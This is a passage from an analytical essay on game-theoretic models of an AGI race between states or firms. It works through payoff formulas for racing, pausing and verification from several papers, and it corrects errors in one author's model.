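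If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm c, which covers loss of control, misuse and war between great powers.

A country that accelerates while its rival stays at the baseline raises its own chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, an increase of 0.5 − x. Being first rather than second is worth A − B. So mutual restraint is stable if

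(0.5 − x)(A − B) < c

If the left-hand side is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Otherwise it is what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, with payoffs ranked as in a stag hunt. The model allows for both, despite the title of their report.

If A = 10, B = 4 and x = 0.2, again only as an illustration, a country gains 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 by accelerating alone, so any shared harm above 1.8 removes the temptation. If accelerating hardly helped, with x at 0.45, a shared harm above 0.3 would be enough. A government that wants its rival to hold back can therefore try to make accelerating less useful, as well as argue that it is dangerous.

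Abraham and colleagues also let the two countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives. In the meantime, each country earns returns from ordinary AI, and it may earn more when both keep to the baseline pace than when it accelerates alone. Restraint can then survive even if c is too small to remove the temptation in a single round, as long as AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round. If c is 1 in the example above, accelerating alone gains a country 0.8 if AGI arrives. If restraint pays 0.2 more in each round before AGI arrives, it is stable while the chance of AGI arriving in each round is below 20%. As AGI gets closer, the case for restraint weakens if c is below 1.8 and strengthens if c is above 1.8. However, restraint may not pay better in the meantime, since a country that accelerates may also get profitable products sooner.

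The model assumes that AGI is certain to arrive, that the two countries are in the same position, and that they agree about the benefits and the risks. It also assumes that the cost c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that changing these assumptions could change the game.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), the preprint behind the KU Leuven essay on the selfish moratorium, drops the assumption that the countries are in the same position. It has not yet been peer-reviewed. In its model, a state that races and wins faces a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses takes no such risk and keeps some chance of winning safely later. When the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about how to build superintelligence, the formula implies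 that two evenly matched states will both keep to a pause if each thinks the catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. At the same 15% risk, Ikaxas's model requires 5.7 times, because a state that holds back in that model has no chance of the prize.

The temptation to race alone is greater for the laggard than for the frontrunner. Suppose the frontrunner has a 73% chance of winning if both pause and a 92% chance if it races alone. The laggard's chance would rise from 27% to 62% if it raced alone. According to the formula, the frontrunner would keep to the pause if a catastrophe were at least 0.4 times as bad as a safe win is good, but the laggard would do so only if it were at least 2.8 times as bad. The laggard could therefore be tempted to break an agreement that the frontrunner would gladly keep.

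These models measure restraint differently, so their thresholds estimate different quantities. In each, a large enough shared danger removes the reason to cheat when the other side is holding back. Root likewise finds that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment to his model could create the conditions for cooperation.

### Racing without a good reason to race

Katja Grace argues that people can race even when racing isn't in their interest, which could explain why companies and governments don't behave as if the shared danger had removed the temptation to build alone. In Time in 2023, she argued that one side in an ordinary arms race can at least get ahead and win, whereas in AI the winner may be the AI itself, so rushing can be the losing move. She compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get across by walking carefully,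 but one person thinks of sprinting because he trusts himself to sprint more carefully than Bob, who might sprint anyway.

Her 2026 essay uses two more images to separate behaviour from incentives. Champions may be playing chess as hard as they can, but if every prize is for checkers, they have misunderstood the tournament. Several cities may be hauling wooden horses through their gates, each afraid that an enemy will get the treasure first, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. A city shouldn't bring in a horse just because the others are doing so.

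Grace thinks the distinction matters because people use the race to justify imposing large risks on others in order to win, and to justify giving up on negotiation because they assume their rivals' incentives make them immovable. Neither justification holds if people are hurrying without the incentives of a race.

Her images show that racing is weak evidence about who gains from it, but not that the racers are mistaken. Some of them may want different things from winning. Grace pointed out in 2023 that whether Meta beats Microsoft may matter little to most people, but it matters a great deal to researchers and investors who want fame and fortune. For them, W may be large enough to justify the risk, although the risk falls on everyone.

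Racing can also be rational for each competitor when nobody likes the result. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model competing firms and find that above a critical market size they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. The worked example shows one way this can happen. At a 20% risk, two states that both build can each expect −1.8, yet neither can do better by stopping alone. An observer who saw them racing could not tell whether they were in a prisoner's dilemma or the bad equilibrium of a stag hunt. The difference matters for diplomacy because in a stag hunt both would be glad to stop if each could count on the other to stop.

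### How sure each side must be

In a stag hunt, holding back can be rational even if a state isn't certain that its rival will do the same. In the worked example, at a 20% risk, holding back is the better choice if the state thinks its rival is more than 44% likely to hold back too. At an 11% risk, just above the crossover, the state would have to be about 90% sure. So a treaty can still collapse because of modest doubts about a rival's compliance, even when neither state would gain by cheating on a rival that complied.

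Katzke and Futerman argue that verification could be far from perfect and still be enough, because a state needs less assurance the more it prefers mutual restraint to a mutual race, and they think it strongly prefers restraint. They add that a superintelligence project would probably need very large data centres, which are visible from satellites. But they concede that more efficient or dispersed training could make cheating harder to detect.

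Their claim about assurance holds if mutual racing becomes worse because the catastrophe does, but not if it becomes worse because losing does. Suppose that falling under a rival's control is as bad as the catastrophe, which is how they think a state concerned with survival would see it. In the worked example, the payoff from losing is then −9 instead of −1, and the payoff from a mutual race at a 20% risk falls from −1.8 to −5.0. But the assurance a state needs rises from 44% to 80%, because being the only one to hold back has become much more dangerous. How bad it is to lose therefore matters a great deal to the assurance needed, although it has no effect on the crossover.

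Each side must also believe that the other fears the danger. Otherwise, a state that believes in the danger, and so has no incentive to break an agreement, will still fear that its rival might. If one state puts the risk at 20% and its rival at 5%, the rival is still in a prisoner's dilemma and will build whether or not the first state does. The first state would have kept an agreement with an equally worried rival, but if it knows that this rival is less worried, it will expect to be left behind and will build too.

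Ikaxas accepts that verification and assurance are the hard part, and claims only that an agreement is feasible as far as the incentives go. This does not show that a state should stop alone. At a 20% risk in the worked example, a state certain that its rival will build gets −2.6 by holding back and −1.8 by building too. Roussel and colleagues find a similar gap between pausing together and pausing alone. In one case, evenly matched states will keep to a mutual pause if the catastrophe is 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, but neither would pause while the other raced unless it were about 8.9 times as bad.

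A government may build superintelligence even if it thinks its rival will probably hold back. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States is about to build it and believes it has a 10% chance of losing control. It also believes that if it stops, there is a 20% chance that China will build, with results it would consider just as bad. A government concerned only with national survival would take the smaller risk and build. Better verification could change its decision by bringing that 20% below 10%. Ikaxas's *Non-exhaustive list of posts I want to write at some point* includes an argument that a leading AI company should pause unilaterally because other companies might follow or regulators might step in.

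## If the rival builds anyway: the argument that a shared danger deters no one

Suppose a state's rival will build superintelligence regardless, and the rival's system would be exactly as likely to escape control as the state's own. The state then faces the same chance of catastrophe whether or not it builds, and its choice affects only who gets the prize if things go well. In a paper on what he calls the "suicide region" (posted in December 2025 and revised in May 2026), David Tan argues from this that a worse catastrophe would not slow the race. In a shorter version, *The Nuclear Fallacy*, published in January 2026 with the Lowy Institute, an Australian foreign-policy think tank, he calls the shared risk of extinction a "cost of doing business".

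### How the catastrophe cancels

In the worked example, with a 20% risk of catastrophe, a state whose rival builds gets −2.6 by holding back and −1.8 by building too. Both payoffs include −1.8 for the catastrophe, which is a 20% chance of losing 9. The state that holds back also has an 80% chance of losing the race, which lowers its payoff by another 0.8. If the catastrophe were eleven times as bad, at −99, the payoffs would be −20.6 and −19.8, and building would still be better by 0.8.

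In Abraham and colleagues' RAND model, too, the shared harm c cannot affect a country's choice if its rival accelerates. With the numbers used earlier (A = 10, B = 4 and x = 0.2), the country then expects 5.2 − c if it keeps to the baseline pace and 7 − c if it accelerates too. The harm lowers both payoffs equally, and it affects the choice only when the rival keeps to the baseline pace.

Tan's model has two states racing to deploy AGI. The first to deploy is the leader and the other is the follower. Their payoffs depend on five quantities:

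- V is the value of AGI that works safely.
- π is the probability that the system is safe when the leader deploys it, so 1 − π is the probability of catastrophe.
- S is the share of V that goes to the follower. It has nothing to do with the sucker's payoff, which has the same letter.
- D is the cost of the catastrophe to each state.
- I is what the leader has to invest.

The leader's expected payoff L and the follower's expected payoff F are

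L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

F = SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both. A state prefers leading to following when L is greater than F, and subtracting one from the other removes D:

(1 − 2S)πV > I

As long as the follower's share is below one half, each state will therefore try to deploy first once V exceeds

I / ((1 − 2S)π)

This is the deployment threshold. Tan compares it with a break-even threshold, the value of V at which the leader's own payoff L reaches zero:

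(I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

Unlike the deployment threshold, this one contains D. If I = 1, S = 0 and π = 0.8, the thresholds are as follows.

| | D = 10 | D = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment threshold | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Break-even threshold | 3.75 | 26.25 |

The suicide region is the range of V between the two thresholds. If V is 3 and D is 10, the leader expects −0.6 and the follower −2. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, but each would rather lead than follow. If D rises to 100, the leader expects −18.6 and the follower −20, so leading is still better by 1.4.

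Two of the formulas in Tan's paper do not follow from these thresholds. His condition for the suicide region to exist is that D is greater than (πV(1 − 2S) − I)/(1 − π). This contains V, although neither threshold does. The region exists when the deployment threshold is below the break-even threshold, and rearranging that inequality gives

D > SI / ((1 − 2S)(1 − π))

If the winner takes everything, S is 0 and a catastrophe of any size is enough. Tan also gets the sign wrong when measuring the region's width as the deployment threshold minus the break-even threshold. Tan says this difference grows with D, but it is negative and becomes more negative. The width is the break-even threshold minus the deployment threshold, which grows from 2.5 to 25 in the example. Tan's conclusion that the region widens still holds after both corrections.

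States deploy in the same circumstances as before, and no sooner, because the deployment threshold stays at 1.25. A wider suicide region means that they expect to lose by deploying in more of those circumstances.

The result also concerns how bad the catastrophe is, not how likely it is. The deployment threshold still depends on π, the probability that the prize materialises, because a less likely prize is less worth investing in. If π falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the threshold doubles to 2.5. This weakens Tan's prediction that a "warning shot", a limited disaster caused by AI, would change little unless it led to new rules. He reasons that people would raise their estimate of D, the severity of a catastrophe, which cancels out. But they would presumably also lower their estimate of π, which would make them somewhat slower to deploy even in his model.

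### The comparison with a nuclear first strike

Tan contrasts the AI race with a nuclear standoff, in which each side can retaliate. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, regard this kind of deterrence as central to the fact that the United States and the Soviet Union never fought a total war. In Tan's nuclear case, π is the probability that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal before it can respond, V is the value of succeeding, and D is the cost of retaliation. A state that waits survives and gets 0. Striking first is then worthwhile only if V exceeds

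(I + (1 − π)D) / π

This threshold rises with D. As D goes from 10 to 100, the threshold rises from 3.75 to 26.25 at π = 0.8, and from 100 to 910 if the enemy's missiles are well hidden and π is only 0.1. So a more terrible war makes a first strike less attractive, but a more terrible AI catastrophe does not change the decision to deploy. On this view, sharing the danger weakens restraint, because a nuclear state can avoid retaliation by not attacking, while a state that refrains from deploying AI still suffers the catastrophe its rival causes.

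The nuclear formula is the break-even formula with S = 0. The two cases differ only because Tan makes different assumptions about the rival. He assumes that the waiting nuclear state's enemy also waits, so the state gets 0, but that the waiting AI state's rival deploys, so the state shares in the catastrophe. Reversing these assumptions reverses the contrast. In the LessWrong post's table for firing nuclear weapons, a state whose enemy strikes does better to strike too, so fear of war does not restrain it either. A state whose rival does not deploy AI gets 0 by waiting, so a larger D is a reason to wait.

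A nuclear state can deter an enemy from striking first by hiding missiles in submarines, even if that enemy doesn't fear accidents. By contrast, the side that first deploys a safe and decisive AI would face no retaliation, at least on Tan's assumption that it dominates everyone else. Only the risk that its own system fails could deter it, and its rival has no obvious way to raise that risk.

### The missing comparison

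Tan's deployment threshold shows whether a state would rather lead or follow, but not whether it would rather deploy than have nobody deploy. That second preference depends on the break-even threshold, which amounts to the crossover in Ikaxas's model with the cost of investment added. If V is 3 and D is 10, a state that deploys gets −0.6, while a state that waits gets 0 as long as its rival waits too. Mutual waiting is then an equilibrium of a single round, even in the middle of the suicide region. An agreement to pause can change what each state expects the other to do, which is enough in a stag hunt. Tan overlooks this when remarking that such agreements are unlikely to work because they do not alter the payoffs.

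*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) reaches Tan's conclusion by another route. It holds that universal acceleration is the only equilibrium, although everybody would prefer coordinated restraint. One reason it gives is that governments see the loss of sovereignty as certain and immediate but catastrophe as only a future possibility, so a risk-averse government will race. Some leaders may think this way, but as Ikaxas pointed out against Ash, a state cannot lose to a rival that is also holding back.

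A defender of Tan can reasonably reply that mutual waiting may not last. AI becomes more valuable as it improves, and once V passes 3.75 in the example, a state gains by deploying alone. If each state expects the other to deploy at that point, it would rather deploy slightly earlier, when V is 3.7, and get −0.04 as the leader than get −2 as the follower. Its rival can work this out and will plan to deploy at 3.6. The same reasoning applies down to 1.25, where leading is no longer better than following. Tan describes something like the first step when he discusses verification. He expects reliable monitoring to calm the race while neither side is close to AGI, but thinks a state that saw its rival about to succeed might deploy an unsafe system in self-defence.

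This unravelling can start only if deploying alone will eventually become worthwhile. If D is 100, nobody gains by doing so until V reaches 26.25, and if the prize will never be worth that much, there is no last moment to pre-empt. The size of the catastrophe therefore affects whether waiting can last, even though it does not affect the comparison between leading and following. Unravelling also depends on the first deployment ending the race, since otherwise the other side could respond.

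*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which a shared danger can deter the racers. At every moment, each of two firms chooses how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances steadily at a fraction g of the firms' top speed. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. Each firm's profits grow with its own progress at a rate α and shrink with its rival's progress at a rate β.

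The outcome depends on the effective hazard, which is roughly the average rate of disaster the firms would face if both started level with safety research and raced. Fudenberg and Koh find two cutoffs for it, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. In one of their examples, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

- Below 0.5, the firms cannot sustain permanent restraint, because either would gain by racing off on its own.
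- Between 0.5 and 1, racing and restraint are both equilibria. The firms prefer restraint, but neither can bring it about just by slowing down.
- Above 1, racing by both at all times is no longer an equilibrium. A leader level with safety research does better to slow to its pace for a while, even if its rival never slows.

In the example the effective hazard is 0.9, so both outcomes are possible. A small leader gets 0.3448 for each unit of its initial profit if it races at once, and 0.3396, only about 1.5% less, if it slows down while its rival keeps racing. If the rival will also slow down once it has caught up, the leader does better by slowing down.

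A greater danger can therefore turn a race that nobody would stop into one that both firms would stop if they trusted each other, and an even greater danger can make permanent racing irrational. Tan's cancellation disappears partly because the danger in this model comes from the most advanced system, so a leader who slows down reduces the danger for as long as the lead lasts. There are limits to what this shows about superintelligence. If safety research is already too far behind, the leader in the model races anyway. Fudenberg and Koh also vary how likely the disaster is, and they don't allow one firm to win everything by finishing first. If the first deployment does win everything, no later response can punish it, and Tan's account of the final sprint is harder to dismiss.

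### How much the winner takes

Much of the pressure to deploy in Tan's model comes from setting S, the follower's share, close to 0. At S = 0.25 the deployment threshold doubles from 1.25 to 2.5, and at S = 0.5 no prize is large enough to make leading better than following. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the assumption that S is close to 0, arguing that the winner would not obviously gain a decisive strategic advantage over the losers. If they are right, the follower keeps a substantial share even without a treaty, and the hurry to deploy comes partly from misjudging the prize.

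Tan's own remedies also work by changing the payoffs. One is a "windfall clause", under which the winner agrees in advance to share the proceeds. The suicide region closes when the follower's share reaches

(1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D)

With D = 10, this is 40% and both thresholds are 6.25. With D = 100, it is about 49%. The clause would be hard to enforce, because a winner powerful enough to make S zero is also powerful enough to break its promise. The follower therefore has least reason to trust the clause in the situation that worries Tan.

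His other remedy is liability that falls on the leader alone. A state or company would have to deposit money in advance and would forfeit it by deploying a system that had not passed an independent safety check. Because the follower pays nothing, this cost does not cancel out. To make the leader take full account of the harm to both sides, the deposit would have to be 2D, or 20 in the smaller example. Tan concedes that nobody could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe. He thinks liability would work best for disasters that people survive, although a smaller deposit would still raise the deployment threshold. Liability would also require an authority that could collect from the competitors, and no such authority exists for rival states.

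### The saviour premium

So far both states have expected the same risk from either system. Tan also considers a state that believes its rival is more careless. If that state holds back, it loses the prize and also exposes itself to what it regards as a more dangerous system. Deploying first therefore has an extra benefit, which Tan calls the saviour premium:

D(π_self − π_rival)

Here π_self is the probability that the state's own system would be safe, and π_rival is the probability it assigns to the rival's system. With S = 0, the deployment threshold becomes

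(I − D(π_self − π_rival)) / π_self

A larger catastrophe now lowers the threshold, so fear of it gives a state a reason to hurry. Suppose a state thinks its own system has a 20% risk of catastrophe and the rival's has 30%. If D is 5, its threshold falls from 1.25 to 0.625. If D is 10, the threshold is zero, and the state would deploy a system worth nothing to it just to stop the rival from deploying a riskier one. If D is 100, a difference in risk of one percentage point is enough to bring the threshold to zero.

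Tan attributes this kind of reasoning to Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, each of whom has at some point justified building AI partly by the faults of whoever might build it otherwise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, contains similar reasoning. It warns that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic therefore does not commit to following its industry-wide recommendations on its own. It says that the situation has not yet arisen, and it has made further commitments that apply if it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same. These conditional commitments fit a stag hunt better than they fit Tan's race, because they allow for competitors changing their behaviour.

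Two rivals can both feel the saviour premium. If each believes its own system is ten percentage points safer than the other's, at least one is wrong, but both will hurry. In Tan's model, hurrying also makes the belief less true, because systems become safer with more research time before deployment. A state that rushes to save the world from a careless rival may therefore deploy a system that is just as unsafe.

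### When the rival would be slower or safer

In Tan's formula, a larger D can also raise the threshold. This happens when a state believes that its rival's system would be safer than its own, which makes π_self − π_rival negative and turns the premium into a penalty. A rival that is no more skilful could still build a safer system by taking longer. Tan assumes that the risk falls exponentially with research time, halving at regular intervals, so if the rival deployed one interval later, its risk would be 10% instead of 20%.

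This table gives the deployment threshold for a state whose own system has a 20% risk, with I = 1 and S = 0 as before. A negative threshold means the state would deploy even a worthless system.

| Risk if the rival deploys instead | D = 10 | D = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5 | 13.75 |
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 30% | 0 | −11.25 |

The cancellation occurs only in the middle row, where the rival would deploy at the same moment with the same risk. In the other rows, the state's incentive depends on its own contribution to the risk, which is the probability of catastrophe if it builds minus the probability if it holds back, given what the rival does. This is ten percentage points in the first row, so the size of the catastrophe is a reason to hold back, and minus ten in the last row, where it is a reason to build.

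The contribution would be exactly zero only by coincidence, although it could be close to zero in a tight race between similar competitors. This is more likely when there are more competitors, because another one is then more likely to be ready to deploy at almost the same time. But if a state well ahead of its rivals stopped, the next system might arrive much later, and safety researchers would have longer to prepare for it. In the simulation in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a 12-month pause by one side alone cuts the probability of catastrophe from 80% to 29% under one assumption about the follower.

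## When stopping alone lowers the danger

A state that stops while its rival carries on may reduce the danger it faces but cannot eliminate it. The size of the reduction depends on how much the state itself was adding to the risk. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) describes a race in which that contribution is zero, but it need not be zero in other races.

In the worked example, if the rival builds at a 20% risk, the state's own project has to add about nine percentage points to the danger before building stops being worthwhile. If the project adds nothing, building is better than holding back by 0.8. Each point it adds lowers the state's expected payoff by 0.09, because the catastrophe is worth −9. If the catastrophe were eleven times as bad, at −99, less than one point would be enough.

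A state can add to the danger because its own project is hazardous, because its rival copies it or hurries to keep up, or because it is far enough ahead to slow down and still win.

### Two projects as two hazards

In Ikaxas's model the first superintelligence determines the outcome, so only one system can cause the catastrophe. Suppose instead that each project has an independent 20% chance of causing it. Both systems are then safe with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, so the risk when both states build is 36%. Building yields −0.36 × 9 = −3.24, because the equal chances of winning and losing cancel out. Holding back still yields −2.6, so the state does better by stopping even though its rival continues.

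Building stops being the better choice before the risk reaches 20%. If the rival's system fails, this state's choice makes no difference. If the rival's system is safe, a state that held back has lost the race and gets −1. A state that built gets 0 on average if its own system is also safe and −9 if it isn't, so it expects −9p, where p is the chance that its system fails. Building is better only if p is below 1/9, or about 11%.

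With a single hazard, two states facing a 20% risk were in a stag hunt, so each needed some confidence that the other would hold back. Adding a second hazard means each does better by holding back, regardless of what the other does. So they no longer need to trust each other's promises, but each must still recognise the danger.

This result depends on how much a state minds losing. If coming second is worth −4 instead of −1, the state switches from building to stopping at a risk of one third. If coming second is as bad as the catastrophe, the state will build at any risk short of certainty.

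The hazards may not be independent either. Two laboratories that train their systems in similar ways could make the same mistake, and if their systems would fail in exactly the same circumstances, stopping one removes none of the danger. At a 20% risk, a state therefore adds between zero and 16 points to the danger if the two systems tend to fail together. Its contribution must be at least a little over half of that maximum for stopping alone to be the better choice.

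If the first superintelligence gives its owner decisive power, the owner can shut down the rival's project before it does any harm, so there is no second hazard. If it doesn't, the rival's system remains dangerous and coming first is worth less. Someone who doubts that the winner takes everything should therefore expect more danger and a smaller prize, which both favour stopping.

Accidents can also happen before anybody has won. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, point out that real programmes involve a series of tests, each of which may be risky. Their model predicts more recklessness when the eventual loser can also contribute to the danger. Each state divides its effort between speed and safety, and overall safety is an average of the two states' safety efforts. If both count equally, a state's precautions protect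 it less than if only the winner's counted, so it takes fewer. In one version, where losing is nearly as bad as a disaster and neither state knows how capable it is, the formula implies that each cuts its safety effort by up to 45%.

This is consistent with the calculation above because the states in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model cannot leave the race and decide only how much care to take. A second hazard can give a state a reason to quit and, if it stays in, a reason to take less care.

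### Rivals that copy or chase

A laggard often relies on the frontrunner's work. It can read the frontrunner's papers, hire its staff, study its products or steal its secrets. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that spying brought the Soviet atomic bomb forward by a year or two. If a laggard depends on copying, the frontrunner contributes part of the danger from the laggard's system, because the laggard would otherwise have built it later or not at all.

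A delay makes the rival's system safer only if somebody uses the time to work on safety. *Against racing to AGI* explains this with a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. A developer's "safety range" is the most capable system it could develop or deploy safely, and its "capability frontier" is the most capable system it has developed or deployed so far. The developer is safe as long as the frontier stays within the range. Racing advances the frontier faster, which gives researchers less time at each level of capability to extend the range, so at any given level they would probably know less about safety than after slower progress.

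In the worked example, a state whose rival builds gets −1.8 by building too. It would also get −1.8 by stopping if that lowered the risk from the rival's system from 20% to 10%, so any larger reduction makes stopping the better choice. Tan assumes that the risk halves at regular intervals of research time, so the rival would have to take slightly more than one extra interval for stopping to be better.

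The rival might even stop. Suppose it will certainly build if the frontrunner builds, but might stop if the frontrunner does. Stopping is then worthwhile for the frontrunner if the chance that the rival follows is above 31%. The earlier threshold of 44% applied when both sides chose at once and neither could influence the other. The threshold is lower here because building would rule out both sides stopping.

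There is some historical evidence that states speed up when a rival gets ahead. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, President Eisenhower gave the speed of the American satellite programme low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. He then made it urgent, and the United States launched its first satellite four months later. Also in October 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built its own quickly. In 1961, the United States learned that it had 40 and the Soviet Union had only four.

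The missile race also shows that a programme started out of fear of a rival can continue after that fear has gone. The United States had more than 1,000 long-range missiles by 1965, four years after learning that it had been ahead. Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one, but the Manhattan Project continued after it was clear that Germany would lose. A frontrunner that stops removes one of its rival's motives, but the rival may by then have others, such as profit, prestige or an enemy elsewhere.

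In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants raced each other, choosing repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the game would last. Unsafe development was faster and paid more immediately, but it built up a risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Participants were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so and when they were behind, and less likely when they were ahead. If governments behaved the same way, a frontrunner that slowed down would make its rival more careful. But these patterns come from exploratory analyses. Each participant also bore the risk privately, so the experiment does not show how people treat a shared danger.

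People also disagree about whether the United States has a rival in this race. One reader of the essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven objected that China mostly wants to spread cheap models through its economy and that the race to superintelligence is largely an American idea. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that opposes a moratorium, has pointed out that Alibaba's head, Eddie Wu, announced a road map towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. An American pause would slow China down if China is mainly reacting to American progress, but the case for pausing alone would need another justification if Alibaba would go ahead regardless.

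### Slowing down and still winning

A frontrunner with a large lead may be able to take precautions without losing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the standard model of this. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI will be safe if it wins. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A safe win is worth 1 and a disaster 0. Losing to a safe rival is worth 1 − e, where e is the teams' enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 losing to a safe rival is as bad as a disaster.

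If the teams know each other's capabilities, the frontrunner wins and chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, or full safety if the lead is at least as large as e. With a lead of 0.4 and an e of 0.5, the frontrunner chooses a safety level of 0.8, leaving a 20% risk. To catch up, the laggard would have to cut its own safety to 0.4. Winning at that level would be worth 0.4, and letting the frontrunner win is also worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the laggard gains nothing by cutting its safety. If the frontrunner tried to be safer, the laggard could gain by overtaking it.

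In the model, a frontrunner with a lead of 0.5 could be completely safe and still win, while one with no lead would have a safety level of zero. A frontrunner that stops until its rival catches up, and then starts racing again, could therefore end up less safe than if it had used its lead to take precautions.

### What each side gains by pausing alone

Roussel and colleagues derive their thresholds for pausing from a similar model, in which two states each either race or pause. Four quantities describe the states' situation.

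- Δ is the frontrunner's lead in capability.
- W is the winner's advantage, from 0 if losing safely is as good as winning to 1 if the winner takes everything.
- C is the cost of losing control, measured against a safe win, which is worth 1.
- σ is technological uncertainty. The larger it is, the less a lead matters.

The safety level s is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, which corresponds to a 15% risk of catastrophe if that state wins. A state's expected payoff is

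P(win) × [s_own − (1 − s_own)C] + P(lose) × [s_rival(1 − W) − (1 − s_rival)C]

The first half covers a win by this state, which may be safe or catastrophic. The second half covers a win by the rival, which gives this state 1 − W if the system is safe and the same loss C if it is not.

If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where e is now the mathematical constant of about 2.718. A state that races against a pausing rival gets a boost, B = (1 − s)/σ. Calling the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice Q, a state whose rival pauses will pause too if

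C ≥ (W / (1 − s)) × (1 − e^(−B)) × Q − 1

A state whose rival races will pause alone if

C ≥ (sW / (1 − s)) × (e^B − 1) × Q − 1

The table gives results for W = 1, σ = 0.1 and B = 1.5. With a lead of 0.2, the frontrunner would have an 88% chance of winning if both raced.

| | Evenly matched | Frontrunner, lead of 0.2 | Laggard, 0.2 behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning if both race | 50% | 88% | 12% |
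| Chance of winning if it pauses alone | 18% | 62% | 3% |
| Risk of catastrophe if both race | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Risk of catastrophe if it pauses alone | 12.3% | 5.7% | 14.6% |
| C at which it pauses with a pausing rival | 1.6 | any | 3.6 |
| C at which it pauses against a racing rival | 8.9 | 1.35 | 16.4 |

The last row depends on how much the state itself adds to the risk. An evenly matched state that races against a racing rival adds 2.7 percentage points to the risk and raises its chance of a safe win from 18% to 42.5%, a gain of 24.3 points. Racing is worthwhile unless the catastrophe is at least 24.3 / 2.7, or about 8.9, times as bad as a safe win is good. A frontrunner adds 9.3 points by racing and gains only 12.6, so it should pause even if the catastrophe is not much worse than a safe win is good. The laggard adds less than half a point because its rival will probably win anyway,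 so pausing would barely reduce the danger.

Roussel and colleagues divide the situations two states can face into four worlds. In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, they might both pause or both race, depending on what each expects of the other. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races, hoping to overtake it. Two evenly matched states are in Preemption if C is below 1.6, in Trust if it is between 1.6 and 8.9, and in Safe Harmony if it is above 8.9.

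With a lead of 0.2, the Trust world disappears. Once C is above 1.35, the frontrunner does better to pause whatever the laggard does. The laggard can predict this pause, so it races if C is below 3.6 and pauses otherwise. The figure of 16.4 doesn't affect the outcome because it applies only when the frontrunner races. An unequal race can therefore be easier to stop than an equal one, provided that both sides know who is ahead and agree that the catastrophe would be several times as bad as a safe win is good.

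### A pause that can still win

These results depend on an unusually attractive kind of pause, in which the pausing state can still win safely. An evenly matched state that pauses alone has an 18% chance of doing so, and a frontrunner has a 62% chance. "Careful development" would be a more natural name for this than "pause". A country that gives up its nuclear weapons keeps no comparable chance of ending up with the only safe arsenal.

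If a state really renounced superintelligence, it would have no chance of winning. A rival that raced would then be certain to win, with the same 15% risk as if both had raced. Renouncing would therefore not lower the risk, so no value of C would be high enough to make the state stop. In this model, the whole case for pausing alone depends on the chance that the careful side wins.

Renunciation could still make sense if it led the rival to take more care. A rival certain of winning would have no reason to take a 15% risk, and in the model it would switch to full safety. The renouncing state would then get 0, because W = 1 means the loser of a safe race gets nothing. If both states raced, it would expect 0.425 − 0.15C, which is less than 0 if C is above about 2.8. A state might therefore prefer to drop out publicly and irreversibly, but only if it trusted the winner to take precautions without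 being forced to.

The thresholds also depend heavily on assumed values that nobody can measure well. Between evenly matched states, doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the threshold for pausing against a racing rival from 8.9 to 2.2. Reducing W to 0.7 lowers it to 5.9. Reducing the risk of racing from 15% to 5% lowers it to 5.2, because a less risky race also gives the racer a smaller boost, so the state that pauses falls less far behind. This happens even though a smaller danger should by itself make pausing less attractive. In reality, a reckless laboratory might take large risks and gain very little speed.

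Roussel and colleagues acknowledge several other simplifications. The model has only two states, each state chooses once instead of adjusting as the race goes on, and the race ends when one develops superintelligence. If the loser can finish its own system later, both projects are hazards, and a state that permanently abandons its project removes more danger than the model counts. They also say that there currently appears to be little room for a moratorium. The model does support their main claim that critics are wrong to treat a pause as necessarily against a state's interests.

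### Distance, hostility and secrecy

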